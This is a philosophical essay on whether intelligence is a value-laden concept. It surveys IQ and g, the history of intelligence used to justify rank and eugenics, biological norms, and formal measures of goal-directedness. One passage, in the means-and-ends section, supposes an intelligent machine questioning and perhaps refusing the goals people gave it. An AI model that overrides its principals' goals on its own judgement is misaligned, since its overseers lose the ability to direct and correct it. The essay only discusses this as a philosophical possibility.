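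Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li raise a different difficulty, which is that g at best settles the boundaries of only the most general level of ability. The psychologist John Carroll distinguished three levels: performance on all mental tasks, on a family of tasks such as those that use working memory, and on a single task such as repeating a string of digits. Ian Deary, who studies human intelligence, reports that researchers disagree about the number, names and content of the families, which vary with the tests they use. He also reports a long-standing worry that g itself varies with the tests. If very different sets of tests gave the same g, the choice between them would matter less, but the narrower abilities would still have no agreed boundaries.

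Statistics also cannot show why g is worth measuring. Psychologists often defend IQ tests by pointing out that the scores predict health, education and success at work. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of the tests, wrote that a test is valid if it improves prediction in a "larger, more important sphere of activity". Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that these outcomes are important because people value them. The predictions may also be partly self-fulfilling. If a school gives its best teachers to the pupils with high scores, those pupils will probably do better later, and the test will look more accurate than it was.

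The objection about importance is weaker than the one about boundaries. People study earthquakes largely because earthquakes kill, but an earthquake's magnitude doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about it. Similarly, g could be a real feature of human minds even if researchers only looked for it because they cared about exam results.

It is less clear that g is a definition of intelligence. Critics cited in *Unsocial Intelligence* point out that the same correlations could have other causes, such as separate abilities strengthening one another as a child grows up. Treating g as shorthand for the correlations between scores avoids this criticism. But then g summarises how people do on certain tests, and we can't tell from that which tests a machine should take.

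### What people used the concept to justify

Cave (2020) argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* that people have repeatedly used the concept of intelligence to justify the rule of some people over others. Because the word was uncommon in English until the late nineteenth century, he also traces related terms such as "reason", when writers used them to mean a higher mental faculty that some people have more of than others.

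Plato wanted philosophers to rule, partly because they were quick to learn. This was radical, but his pupil Aristotle used a similar idea to defend the existing order. Aristotle held that some people are born to rule and others to obey, and that those who lack reason are slaves by nature. He thought men generally had more reason than women, and that men who worked with their minds had more than those who worked with their bodies.

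According to Cave, this view was far from dominant for the next two thousand years. Christians valued piety above mental ability, and kings claimed to rule by inheritance or by the will of God. Aristotle's argument became attractive again from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with men of talent and European powers wanted to justify conquest. Colonisers claimed that the peoples they conquered were mentally inferior and so unfit to govern themselves or their own lands.

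In the nineteenth century, scientists looked for measurements to support such claims. They tried measuring skulls, but the results didn't match the ranking of races they expected. Francis Galton then tried to measure mental ability more directly. He argued that it was hereditary and determined success in life, and he coined the word "eugenics" for attempts to improve a population by controlling who has children. Intelligence tests became the eugenicists' main tool for deciding who should have children.

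Binet had not intended his test for fine rankings. Lewis Terman, an American psychologist and eugenicist, published an expanded version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences". During the First World War, psychologists in his circle gave tests to 1.75 million American soldiers. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the data to rank racial groups, with "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. His work contributed to much stricter immigration laws, which severely limited how many Jews from central and eastern Europe could enter the United States as the Nazis were gaining power. Brigham later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

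The history shows that people have drawn conclusions about rank and entitlement from claims about intelligence, as Anderson's second condition requires. It doesn't show that those conclusions are part of what the word "intelligence" means. Scientists also used skull size, a purely descriptive quantity, to support such conclusions. Cave says that these abuses don't discredit the whole of intelligence testing. He takes no position on the science of general intelligence and doesn't suggest that we stop using the word.

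Cave also shows that the prestige of intelligence has changed. He notes that people in the eighteenth century considered industriousness and frugality most important. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave thinks this is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent, and he cites Deary's remark that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom or altruism. The change in prestige poses a problem for the thick-concept argument, because if people can admire reasoning ability more in one century than in another and still be talking about the same ability, the admiration may not be part of the concept.

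### Means and ends

*Unsocial Intelligence* calls Legg and Hutter's view the instrumentality thesis, because it treats intelligence as only the ability to find means to whatever goals an agent has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the idea with a machine whose only final goal is to fill the world with paperclips. Under this thesis, the machine could be extremely intelligent even though its goal is plainly not worth pursuing.

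*Unsocial Intelligence* argues that defining intelligence only as skill at finding ways to achieve goals is itself a choice of values. Intelligence could also include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine with this ability might question, and perhaps refuse, the goals people gave it. The choice of definition also affects the future, because a field that uses the narrower one is more likely to build machines that pursue their designers' goals and can't question them.

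Legg and Hutter could reply that they are separating two abilities to study one of them. Anyone who wants to study the other can give it a different name, such as wisdom. Defining intelligence this way may well influence what people build, but a definition doesn't refer to values merely because adopting it has consequences people care about.

A definition of intelligence that includes the ability to choose worthwhile goals would certainly refer to human values, because nobody could test a machine for this ability without a standard of what is worthwhile. If the ordinary concept of intelligence includes this ability, a value-free definition leaves out part of the concept. Ordinary usage is mixed on whether it does. If a brilliant mathematician gave up her work to collect bus tickets, some people would say she was wasting her intelligence, and others would say it wasn't a very intelligent thing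 to do.

The paperclip example favours the narrower concept. We can understand that the machine is extremely intelligent while thinking its goal absurd, so at least one familiar use of "intelligent" doesn't require us to approve of the goal.

### The observer's side

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam doubt that intelligence is one thing. They think it is a label humans give to a jumble of separate traits that helped their ancestors thrive. These traits appeared at different times. Our ancestors were making sharp stone tools about 3.4 million years ago, speech probably came much later, and writing is less than 10,000 years old. Because the traits now occur together in people, we expect to find them together elsewhere. We may assume that a sea otter that uses tools also plans ahead or recognises itself in a mirror, but using tools implies neither.

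They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but appears only to an observer in the right place with the right kind of eyes. In their view, the observer of intelligence contributes surprise. We call behaviour intelligent when it solves a problem in a way we didn't expect, and we tend to stop once we can explain it. California ground squirrels seem clever to people when they chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent. The same squirrels don't seem clever when they freeze in front of cars, although keeping still is an inherited defence that usually protects them from predators. People judge machines in the same way. Chess seemed to be a mark of intelligence until computers beat the best human players.

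Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* similarly criticizes animal research for often comparing animals with human infants or setting them tasks that suit human strengths.

Surprise may explain when people call an animal intelligent, but it can't determine which animals have the ability. Desmond and Haslam describe jumping spiders that plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even when they can no longer see the prey. They add that our discovery of this didn't change what the spiders had been doing all along. A defender of a factual definition can likewise argue that the spiders could plan before anyone was surprised by it.

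The other half of Desmond and Haslam's view makes the concept anthropocentric but not clearly value-laden. Archaeologists can study which traits helped human ancestors survive without judging that those traits are good. But Desmond and Haslam also say that people use the label to pick out characteristics they value in one another, which is closer to Anderson's position. They would like researchers to study how each species succeeds in its own way instead of asking how closely it resembles us. This is similar to Legg and Hutter's idea of judging an agent by its own goals, except that Desmond and Haslam would rather not call such success intelligence.

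### Could an outsider pick out the intelligent things?

People who work on AI alignment use "value-laden" in a more exact sense. *Value-laden*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, calls a category value-laden if an agent couldn't reliably identify its members without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. Suppose an AI has to cure a patient's cancer without any important side effects. One cure raises thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, which probably doesn't matter. Another raises serotonin by 5 per cent and changes the patient's mood, which probably does matter. The AI could predict both effects perfectly and still not know which one people would consider important.

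Whether vodka counts as a "poison" similarly depends partly on how bad one thinks its effects on the body are, although the effects themselves are a matter of biology. The category "person" becomes hard to apply in new cases. An AI might learn it from ordinary examples and then encounter a frozen human brain whose owner hoped that doctors would one day revive it. Physically, the brain is in many ways more like a rock than a living person, so the AI would have to know what people care about and why to see why the brain might deserve protection.

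We can test whether the concept of intelligence contains human values by imagining an outsider that knows all of physics and biology but nothing about what humans want. It could apply Legg and Hutter's concept to an octopus or a chess program, because it would need to know only how well the system did in various environments. To judge how well people reach their own goals, it would have to learn what those goals were, but it would be learning facts about the people it was judging. By this test, Legg and Hutter's concept is not value-laden.

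The everyday word "intelligence" is a harder case. The immune system learns, remembers and defeats pathogens it has never encountered, yet few people would call it intelligent. The reason may be that it doesn't plan. If so, the outsider could discover the difference by studying biology. But perhaps the reason is that people have never needed to assess an immune system as they assess a friend or a rival. In that case, the outsider would need to know about human concerns.

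Comparing intelligence is harder still. Suppose a diplomat can calm an angry crowd but plays chess badly, while a grandmaster has the opposite strengths. The outsider could measure both abilities precisely and still not know which person was more intelligent, unless it also knew how much each ability counted. If that depends on what people care about, "more intelligent" is value-laden in such cases. But the outsider would only need to know what people value to use the word as we do. It wouldn't have to care about diplomacy or chess itself.

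### Replacing the everyday concept

A scientist can accept all this and still decide to replace the everyday concept with a better one. Carnap called this procedure explication, and Chen adopts it for intelligence. Carnap's example was "fish", which once covered most animals that live in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes aquatic mammals, which Carnap called Piscis. He thought such a replacement could be more or less satisfactory, but not strictly right or wrong. He judged it by its similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

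The requirement of similarity stops a scientist from changing the subject completely. Chen points out that defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but nobody would accept it because it has so little to do with what we mean by the word. Carnap still allowed considerable differences between the old concept and the new one. Just as scientists could exclude whales from the concept of fish, they could remove the praise from the concept of intelligence.

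Carnap called a concept fruitful if it helps scientists state many general laws, but a concept that is useful to scientists may be less useful to other people. Piscis is useful to a zoologist studying how animals breathe or reproduce, but a harbour official who charges a fee on everything boats bring in might prefer the old concept of fish. Chen hopes that one definition of intelligence will help decision-makers, scientists and the public, though these groups may need different definitions. *Unsocial Intelligence* observes that a common standard suited to assessing the risks of AI may not be the best for measuring its progress, and that choosing a standard for assessing risk already involves a view of which risks are most important.

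The usefulness Carnap had in mind is an epistemic value when the purpose is to find general laws, so choosing a definition for that purpose requires no moral judgement. But a government that wants a definition to decide which machines to regulate has to choose it partly by what it wants to prevent.

Carnap found that scholars who argued about the nature of probability were often discussing two different concepts: the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. The dispute about intelligence may partly be of this kind. Legg and Hutter want to define skill at reaching goals, while Cave is interested in the quality by which people have ranked one another. A value-free definition of that skill would not refute what Cave says about the quality used for ranking. But anyone who uses the definition would have to avoid later treating the skill as praiseworthy,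 for example by concluding that a machine with a higher score deserves more authority.

### Meeting a standard and endorsing it

Ernest Nagel argued in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that people often confuse two kinds of value judgement. Someone can judge how far a thing meets a standard, or can approve or disapprove of it. In Nagel's example, a physiologist who finds that an animal has far fewer red blood cells than normal can say that it is anaemic without deciding whether this is bad. A vet would probably be sorry about it, and a researcher who needs anaemic animals for an experiment might be pleased, but they would agree on the diagnosis.

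The same distinction applies to intelligence. An examiner can report that a candidate did extremely well on a reasoning test without admiring people who are good at such tests. A general can judge that the enemy commander is highly intelligent while wishing he were less so. If "intelligent" means meeting a certain standard, we can establish that someone meets it without endorsing it.

Anderson's followers can accept this and ask where the standard came from. Physiologists largely agree about anaemia because they know that an animal with too few red blood cells can't carry enough oxygen to its tissues. There is no comparable agreement about intelligence. Nagel's distinction shows how someone can apply a standard without approving of it, but it doesn't help us choose between a standard based on quick reasoning and one based on good judgement about people.

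### Whether description and evaluation can be separated

Some philosophers, such as R. M. Hare, have held that a thick concept consists of a description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. If so, we can drop the attitude and still pick out the same things. We could then remove the praise from "intelligent" and keep an ordinary description of certain abilities.

Others, such as John McDowell, think the two parts can't be separated so neatly. Suppose someone who knows nothing about gardening has a list of every plant a gardener has called a weed. When a new plant comes up, the list may not help, because the plants on it have no botanical feature in common. To know whether the new plant is a weed, the newcomer has to understand what the gardener wants from the garden. McDowell argues that the evaluation guides how people apply the concept to new cases, so someone with no understanding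 of the evaluation couldn't keep applying the concept correctly. The frozen brain raises the same difficulty for an AI that has learned the word "person" from examples.

"Intelligent" seems to fall between the two views. People can agree that a paperclip machine is intelligent while despising its goal, which suggests that they can sometimes separate description from praise. But it is hard to say whether the diplomat or the grandmaster is more intelligent without judging which ability matters more.

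Risjord and colleagues argue that even if McDowell is right, a test of intelligence need not rest on moral or political judgements. They use research on racial segregation to explain why. In the late 1980s the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton compared 20 measures of segregation, found that the measures formed five groups, and identified these with five patterns of where people live. They called a minority group hypersegregated if it scored at least 0.6 on four of the five.

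One of these measures compares how two groups are spread across a city. For each neighbourhood, one takes the share of the minority group who live there and subtracts the share of white residents who do. One then adds up the sizes of these differences and halves the total. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods. Eighty per cent of the minority group and 20 per cent of white residents live in the first, and the other 20 and 80 per cent live in the second. The score is:

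½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6

Values helped Massey and Denton decide what to count as segregation. Risjord and colleagues argue that Massey and Denton included living near the centre of a city presumably because it was an undesirable place to live, with the oldest and worst housing. But someone who approved of segregation would calculate the same score of 0.6. Risjord and colleagues conclude that values can be part of a concept's meaning without influencing the evidence that a particular city fits it.

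Similarly, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that ethical values should help researchers of intelligence decide what to test and what a test is for, but that after that, only epistemic values should influence how they judge the results. The critics can therefore accept that a machine's score is a fact and still claim that people's values helped determine what it measures. Legg and Hutter could grant this about the everyday concept of intelligence and still prefer their own, much as zoologists kept Piscis although it left out whales.

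## The case that goals and norms exist without humans

Some researchers agree that nothing can be intelligent unless some states are better for it than others, but hold that this ranking can belong to the system itself. Their main example is living things. A plant in a dark cupboard is doing badly even if nobody knows it is there. If they are right, a definition of intelligence could depend on a norm, a standard by which things can go well or badly, without depending on human judgement.

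### Organisms that keep themselves going

The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo developed this argument from how a cell maintains itself. A cell takes in material and uses it to build its membrane and molecular machinery, which let it take in more material. Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana called this self-production "autopoiesis". Unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything, a cell falls apart if this process stops. Some conditions therefore help the cell survive and others threaten its survival, and the argument is that this makes them good or bad for the cell.

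Varela's example was a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often if the sugar concentration has been rising over the last few seconds, so over many runs it drifts towards more sugar. A chemist could describe the sugar molecules completely without using the word "food". Sugar is food only in relation to an organism whose metabolism uses it to stay alive, and this relation would hold even if there were no people.

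Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone distinguishes only between being alive and being dead. By that standard, a bacterium in a rich sugar solution is no better off than one in a weak solution, because both are alive. He added a further condition, adaptivity, which means that the organism can register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and act before it reaches them. Conditions can then be better or worse for the organism by degrees.

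A norm also has to allow for mistakes. The biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food but that resemble ones it can. It gains nothing by reaching them, so by the standard of self-maintenance the bacterium has made a mistake, whether or not anyone judges it to be one.

One can doubt the step from "keeps it going" to "good for it". A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but few people would think a draught was bad for the flame. Di Paolo can answer that a flame doesn't adjust its behaviour when it is close to going out. This separates the two cases, but it doesn't explain why adjustment should make persistence good for the thing that persists.

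### Functions and selection

Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so self-maintenance can't be the standard for whether swimming upstream succeeds. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead define a trait's function as whatever its earlier versions did that led natural selection to preserve it. On this definition, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and the sound didn't.

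The same history supplies a norm. A heart that has never pumped properly because of a birth defect still has the function of pumping, so it is malfunctioning. A stone can't pump blood either, but it isn't malfunctioning, because it has no such history. Natural selection can supply this norm without intending anything.

On the historical account, a function need not be good for the organism. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA, the t haplotype, that spreads by damaging sperm that lack it, although mice that inherit two copies often die or are sterile. Selection has preserved the DNA because it damages those sperm, so damaging them is its function. The account therefore gives a factual standard for success, but a weaker one than Varela's, which was meant to identify what matters to the organism itself.

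Robert Cummins proposed a rival account in 1975, in which a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole that a researcher wants to explain. On this account, the researcher's interest helps determine what counts as a function. Biologists use the word both ways, so their talk of functions doesn't prove that norms exist independently of observers.

### Preferred states in the free energy principle

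An organism can survive in only a small share of its physically possible states. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, anything that stays within such limits behaves as though it were keeping its observations unsurprising. The surprise of an observation is −ln p, where p is the observation's probability under the organism's model. If a dog's model gives a probability of 0.98 to a normal body temperature and 0.02 to an abnormal one, the surprise is about 0.02 for the first and 3.9 for the second. Organisms can't usually calculate surprise exactly, so in the theory they reduce free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. A dog can do this by revising its model or by changing what it observes, for instance by moving into the shade.

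A preferred state, in this theory, is simply one to which the model gives a high probability. To choose between actions, the dog compares the outcomes it predicts with the outcomes it prefers. Suppose that it predicts a normal temperature with a probability of 0.9 if it moves into the shade and 0.3 if it stays in the sun. The standard formula for the difference between two sets of probabilities gives:

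shade: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.98) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.02) ≈ 0.08

sun: 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.98) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.02) ≈ 2.13

The dog moves into the shade because the difference is smaller there. (The full theory adds a term that favours actions whose results will be informative.) The description of the organism already includes the goal as a set of probabilities, so no separate reward is necessary.

But someone has to specify the probabilities. Friston attributes an animal's preferences to evolution and experience, whereas in a computer simulation the programmer usually types them in. The principle is also so broad that it gives a stone preferences, because a stone stays within a narrow range of states for a long time. We learn little about goals from such a theory. Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that some of Friston's followers confuse the model with the thing modelled. The theory needs a statistical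 boundary between the organism and its surroundings, and they think these boundaries are often part of the researcher's model.

### Cells and organs

The biologist Michael Levin argues in *The Space Of Possible Minds* that each cell, molecular network, tissue and organ in a body has inherited its own goals and ways of solving problems. The liver and kidneys, for example, work to keep the body's chemistry within certain limits. Even networks of genes and proteins can show Pavlovian conditioning, in which a response to one stimulus comes to be triggered by another.

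Levin's best evidence is that cells can produce the right result without step-by-step instructions. A 24-hour treatment can start a frog regrowing a leg, and the cells then continue for a year and a half without further direction. A simple electrical pattern can make cells elsewhere in a frog's body build an eye, and those cells sometimes recruit neighbours that the experimenters never touched. Levin explains cancer similarly, saying that a cell that loses its electrical connection to the others returns to the goals of a single cell and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. He describes this as a shrinking of the cell's self rather than an increase in selfishness.

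These experiments show that groups of cells reach the same outcome by different routes. It is harder to establish whether that outcome is their goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites work that explains flatworm regeneration and bacterial behaviour without mentioning intentions. Levin would probably not object to such explanations, since he thinks a low-level account can be correct without being the best way to understand the whole. He also says that words such as "machine" and "mind" name ways for systems to relate to one another and have never been clear-cut, objective categories.

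### Whether this reaches a trained network

A neural network doesn't build or repair itself. People replace its hardware and pay for its electricity. Giving a wrong answer doesn't bring a language model any closer to falling apart. Nothing is good or bad for the model by the standard of Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo.

An engineer could connect a network to a robot that seeks out a charging point when its battery runs low. This looks more like a bacterium seeking sugar, but the robot's body depends on what the robot does much less than a bacterium's does, if at all. A robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and work again when someone charges it, while a starved bacterium eventually decomposes.

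The historical account of function applies more easily. Training changes a network's weights according to how they affect the loss. If training preserved part of a network because it detected edges in images and this lowered the loss, detecting edges could be that part's function, and it would be malfunctioning if it stopped. Millikan's basic idea does not require the selection to be natural. But people chose the objective used to select the weights, so humans are still part of this norm's history. Whether the network also acquires that objective as its own goal is a separate question.

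Language model training has a closer mathematical connection with the free energy principle. The usual loss in a model's first round of training is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the next piece of text. Friston's surprise has the same formula, so training makes ordinary text less surprising in his sense. But the model can't act during this round to make the text more predictable, as the dog can move into the shade, and its probabilities describe what people write rather than any condition of the model itself.

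Levin doesn't think that being made of silicon rules a machine out. But he says that today's AI, unlike a body, has reliable parts with little agency of their own, and he doesn't claim that it uses the self-construction that selfhood in living things depends on. On all these accounts, norms are therefore easier to find in organisms than in the machines whose intelligence people want to measure, unless norms that came from the machine's makers count.

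### Goals as an observer's way of predicting

A sceptic can reply that even the bacterium has no goals, and that we read them into it because this makes its behaviour easier to follow. The philosopher Daniel Dennett viewed this habit more favourably. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as it was designed or evolved to. In the intentional stance, we work out what the thing would want and believe, given its situation, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those wants and beliefs.

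Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow the billions of changes in its circuits, but she can still predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour in this way, and that there is no further question of whether it really has them.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, used this idea to repair McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which referred to achieving goals without explaining what it is to have one. *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) adds that a system counts as achieving goals if it is more useful to think about the results it brings about than about how it works inside. In Sutton's example, a person living in a house thinks of the thermostat as keeping the rooms at a certain temperature,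 while a technician repairing it thinks of it as a set of parts, one of which isn't working. According to Matuschak's notes (*Rich Sutton*), an earlier version of Sutton's argument credits Dennett with the view that having a goal is part of the relation between a system and its observer.

The thermostat can therefore have a goal for one observer and not for another. Under Sutton's definition, its intelligence would also depend on the observer, which is odd because the thermostat itself is the same. One could avoid this by saying that a system has a goal if any observer would find it more useful to understand it in terms of outcomes than mechanisms, but then nearly everything would have goals.

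Sutton's other writings suggest stricter tests. In *Mind is About Information*, Sutton (2001) describes purpose as varying the means to reach a fixed end, a criterion he takes from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water stops when it meets an upturned jar, whereas a frog keeps trying until it gets round the jar. Sutton calls a thermostat "slightly mindlike" because it turns a large physical quantity into a small signal and acts on it, but its only means is switching the heating on or off. Sutton (2023) describes goals as maximising a reward, a number that the agent receives from outside. An ordinary thermostat receives no reward, so it would fail this test, although it passes the householder's test.

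*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats a thermostat's set temperature as a minimal instruction from its user. The thermostat doesn't count as an agent because it can compare the current temperature with this setting but can't judge how much the difference matters in a given situation. By contrast, *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) mentions some definitions that extend agency to thermostats and others that equate it with self-maintenance, and allows that different fields may need different definitions.

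### Shorter descriptions

"Useful" is vague, so some researchers have tried to replace it with a quantity. Yudkowsky proposed crediting a system with a goal when doing so makes the total description of its behaviour shorter. The description has to include the goal, since otherwise one could invent a goal complicated enough to fit any behaviour.

Suppose a delivery robot passes 100 junctions, each with four exits. Listing its choices takes two bits per junction, or 200 bits. Suppose also that at all but three junctions it takes the exit on the shortest open route to room 12, and that stating this goal takes 40 bits. Identifying the three exceptions takes about 17 bits, and specifying the wrong exit at each adds about five in total. The description that uses the goal is therefore about 62 bits long, or about 138 bits shorter than the list.

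Describing a system by its goal also has to be shorter than describing its mechanism. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always lands heads. Saying that the coin always wants to land heads is no shorter than saying that it always does. Similarly, for a basic thermostat, "switches the heating on below 20 degrees" is about as short as "tries to keep the room at 20 degrees". If a controller also used the weather forecast, the price of electricity and the family's habits, its mechanism would take much longer to describe, but its goal might take hardly any more words. By this test, the complicated controller has a goal, while the basic thermostat barely qualifies as having one.

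The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, as Bennett says of short programs, and on what the observer knows. If someone finds a shorter description of the robot's wiring, the robot might lose its goal without any change in how it moves.

### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. The formula measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

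Their simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row, with cheese at either the left or the right end. The researcher first writes down the relevant variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. The next step is to state a possible goal as a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse could pursue this goal with any degree of skill, so for every level of success the researcher works out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond the goal and the level of skill. Finally, the researcher finds which of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse and compares it with a random guess:

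goal-directedness = average log-probability of the mouse's choices under the best model − average log-probability under random guessing

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The second is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of about 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable and score about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chose at random would score 0.

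Doubling all the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score for such behaviour could be made negative.

A thermostat can be put in the place of the mouse. Suppose that the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and that heating a cold room or leaving a warm one unheated brings it to 20 degrees. One can then test different thermostats against two possible goals, keeping the room at 20 degrees and making it as hot as possible:

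| Thermostat | Goal: 20 degrees | Goal: as hot as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.69 | 0 |
| Correct four times in five | 0.19 | 0 |
| Stuck on | 0 | 0.69 |
| Wired backwards | 0.69 | 0 |
| Switches at random | 0 | 0 |

The thermostat stuck on gets the room to 20 degrees half the time, as random switching would, so the goal of 20 degrees doesn't help predict what it does. It is perfectly directed at making the room hot. A householder would call it broken, but nothing in the formula corresponds to "broken". The thermostat wired backwards gets a top score in the first column because it reliably avoids 20 degrees.

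When a researcher doesn't know the goal, the method searches a set of possible utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method with both known and unknown goals on a program that had to cross a small grid to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. In one experiment, they raised the share of random moves from 10 to 90 per cent. The score for the known goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and the score for the best-fitting goal fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

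In another experiment, the program always made the best possible moves, but MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the known goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more ways of behaving lead to it. The score for the best-fitting goal hardly changed, going from 34.3 to 35.4. The program consistently headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the one it had. This is a problem for identifying the program's real goal, since the method gave a higher score to one the researchers hadn't set. The search for the best-fitting goal is also imperfect, since with a single goal square it returned a lower score than the known goal's, and the researchers warn that it may give only a lower bound.

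They also acknowledge that the result depends heavily on which variables one chooses. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly directed at its own actions, so they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. The score would also be misleadingly low if a system were pursuing something that nobody thought to include. They recommend treating the score as evidence about a system's goals, so a low score doesn't show that it has none.

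Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure at all. It isn't clear, for instance, whether a mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. Two mice competing for the same cheese are hard to model because each has to anticipate the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Looking inside the system may not help, because the same goal can have many physical forms. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that other programs did no better than chance at identifying the task from a network's weights.

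That experiment is a weak basis for a general conclusion. The tasks were artificial, the networks were simple, and a different method of reading the weights might have succeeded, as the researchers partly concede. The ambiguity about the cheese is more serious, though experiments can reduce it, for example by replacing the cheese with bread or feeding the mouse first. If no possible experiment could distinguish between two descriptions of the mouse's goal, it is hard to see what fact about the mouse the measure leaves out.

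### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, much as a measurement of speed does. It defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Following the philosophers Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, it gives four conditions for agency and claims that each involves an arbitrary choice.

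An agent needs a boundary. A thermostat's boundary could be drawn around the temperature sensor alone, the sensor and the switch, or the whole heating system. An agent must also be the source of its own actions. Whether the thermostat or the cold air causes the heating to come on depends on which variables the causal model includes.

The third condition is having a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal, and a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of this problem. If every outcome has a reward of zero, no choice is better than another, so all behaviour is optimal. Behaviour alone therefore can't identify a unique goal, and deciding which goals are meaningful requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple ones.

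Lastly, an agent has to adapt. Whether the thermostat adapts depends on which changes one decides to count. Its output changes with the temperature, but it always follows the same rule.

Abel and colleagues have shown convincingly that one must make some choices before calling a thermostat an agent, but that doesn't make all the choices equally good. A frame in which the agent consists of the thermostat and a cloud over another city would be useless for predicting anything. They acknowledge that they don't know how best to select a frame, and they offer a philosophical argument without a formal proof. The comparison with speed is also incomplete. Physicists have equations for converting a measurement from one frame to another, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame, but nobody has yet worked out either for agency.

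### Observers who aren't human

Even if goals depend on an observer, the observer doesn't have to be a person. A fox chasing a rabbit does better if it heads for the burrow than if it follows the rabbit's every turn. The fox may have no concept of a goal, but it benefits because the rabbit's movements can be predicted from where it is heading. Any observer that had to predict rabbits with limited time and brainpower could benefit in the same way.

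Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone, and so would have no practical need to credit us with beliefs or desires. Suppose a man telephones his wife to say he is bringing a guest home for dinner. A human listener can predict from that one sentence that two people will soon arrive at the house. A Martian could make the same prediction only by tracking an enormous number of particles, and if it didn't know about beliefs and desires, it would be amazed that the human could do it so easily. Dennett concluded that the Martians would be missing a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone uses it.

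The human and the Martian differ in how much they can calculate, but neither has to approve of dinner guests. Likewise, two people with opposite moral views would get the same scores for the thermostats in the table if they used the same variables and goals. *Agency in Physics* (2020) suggests that describing something as an agent means ignoring some of the physical links between it and the rest of the world. A physicist who says "if we compress the gas, it gets hotter" treats the compression as a free choice and leaves out whatever caused it. She simplifies the description without judging what is worth doing.

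Human interests can still enter through the choice of what to observe. People test thermostats against the goal of 20 degrees because they like rooms about that warm. A heat-loving lizard might choose the other column, which gives the top score to the thermostat that is stuck on. Both scores would be correct because they measure performance against different goals. Sutton's wording leaves more room for human interests, because what is useful to a householder depends on what the householder wants. If "useful" means only "helpful for prediction", the remaining value is epistemic.

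Making every goal depend on an observer seems to create an infinite regress. An observer who finds a description useful seems to have an aim, if only to predict something. If the observer has that aim only because a second observer finds it useful to say so, the second observer needs a third, and so on. Varela's followers can stop the regress at organisms, which they think have needs before anyone describes them. One can also follow MacDermott and colleagues and define usefulness as an improvement in prediction, which is a mathematical relation that holds even if nobody works it out.

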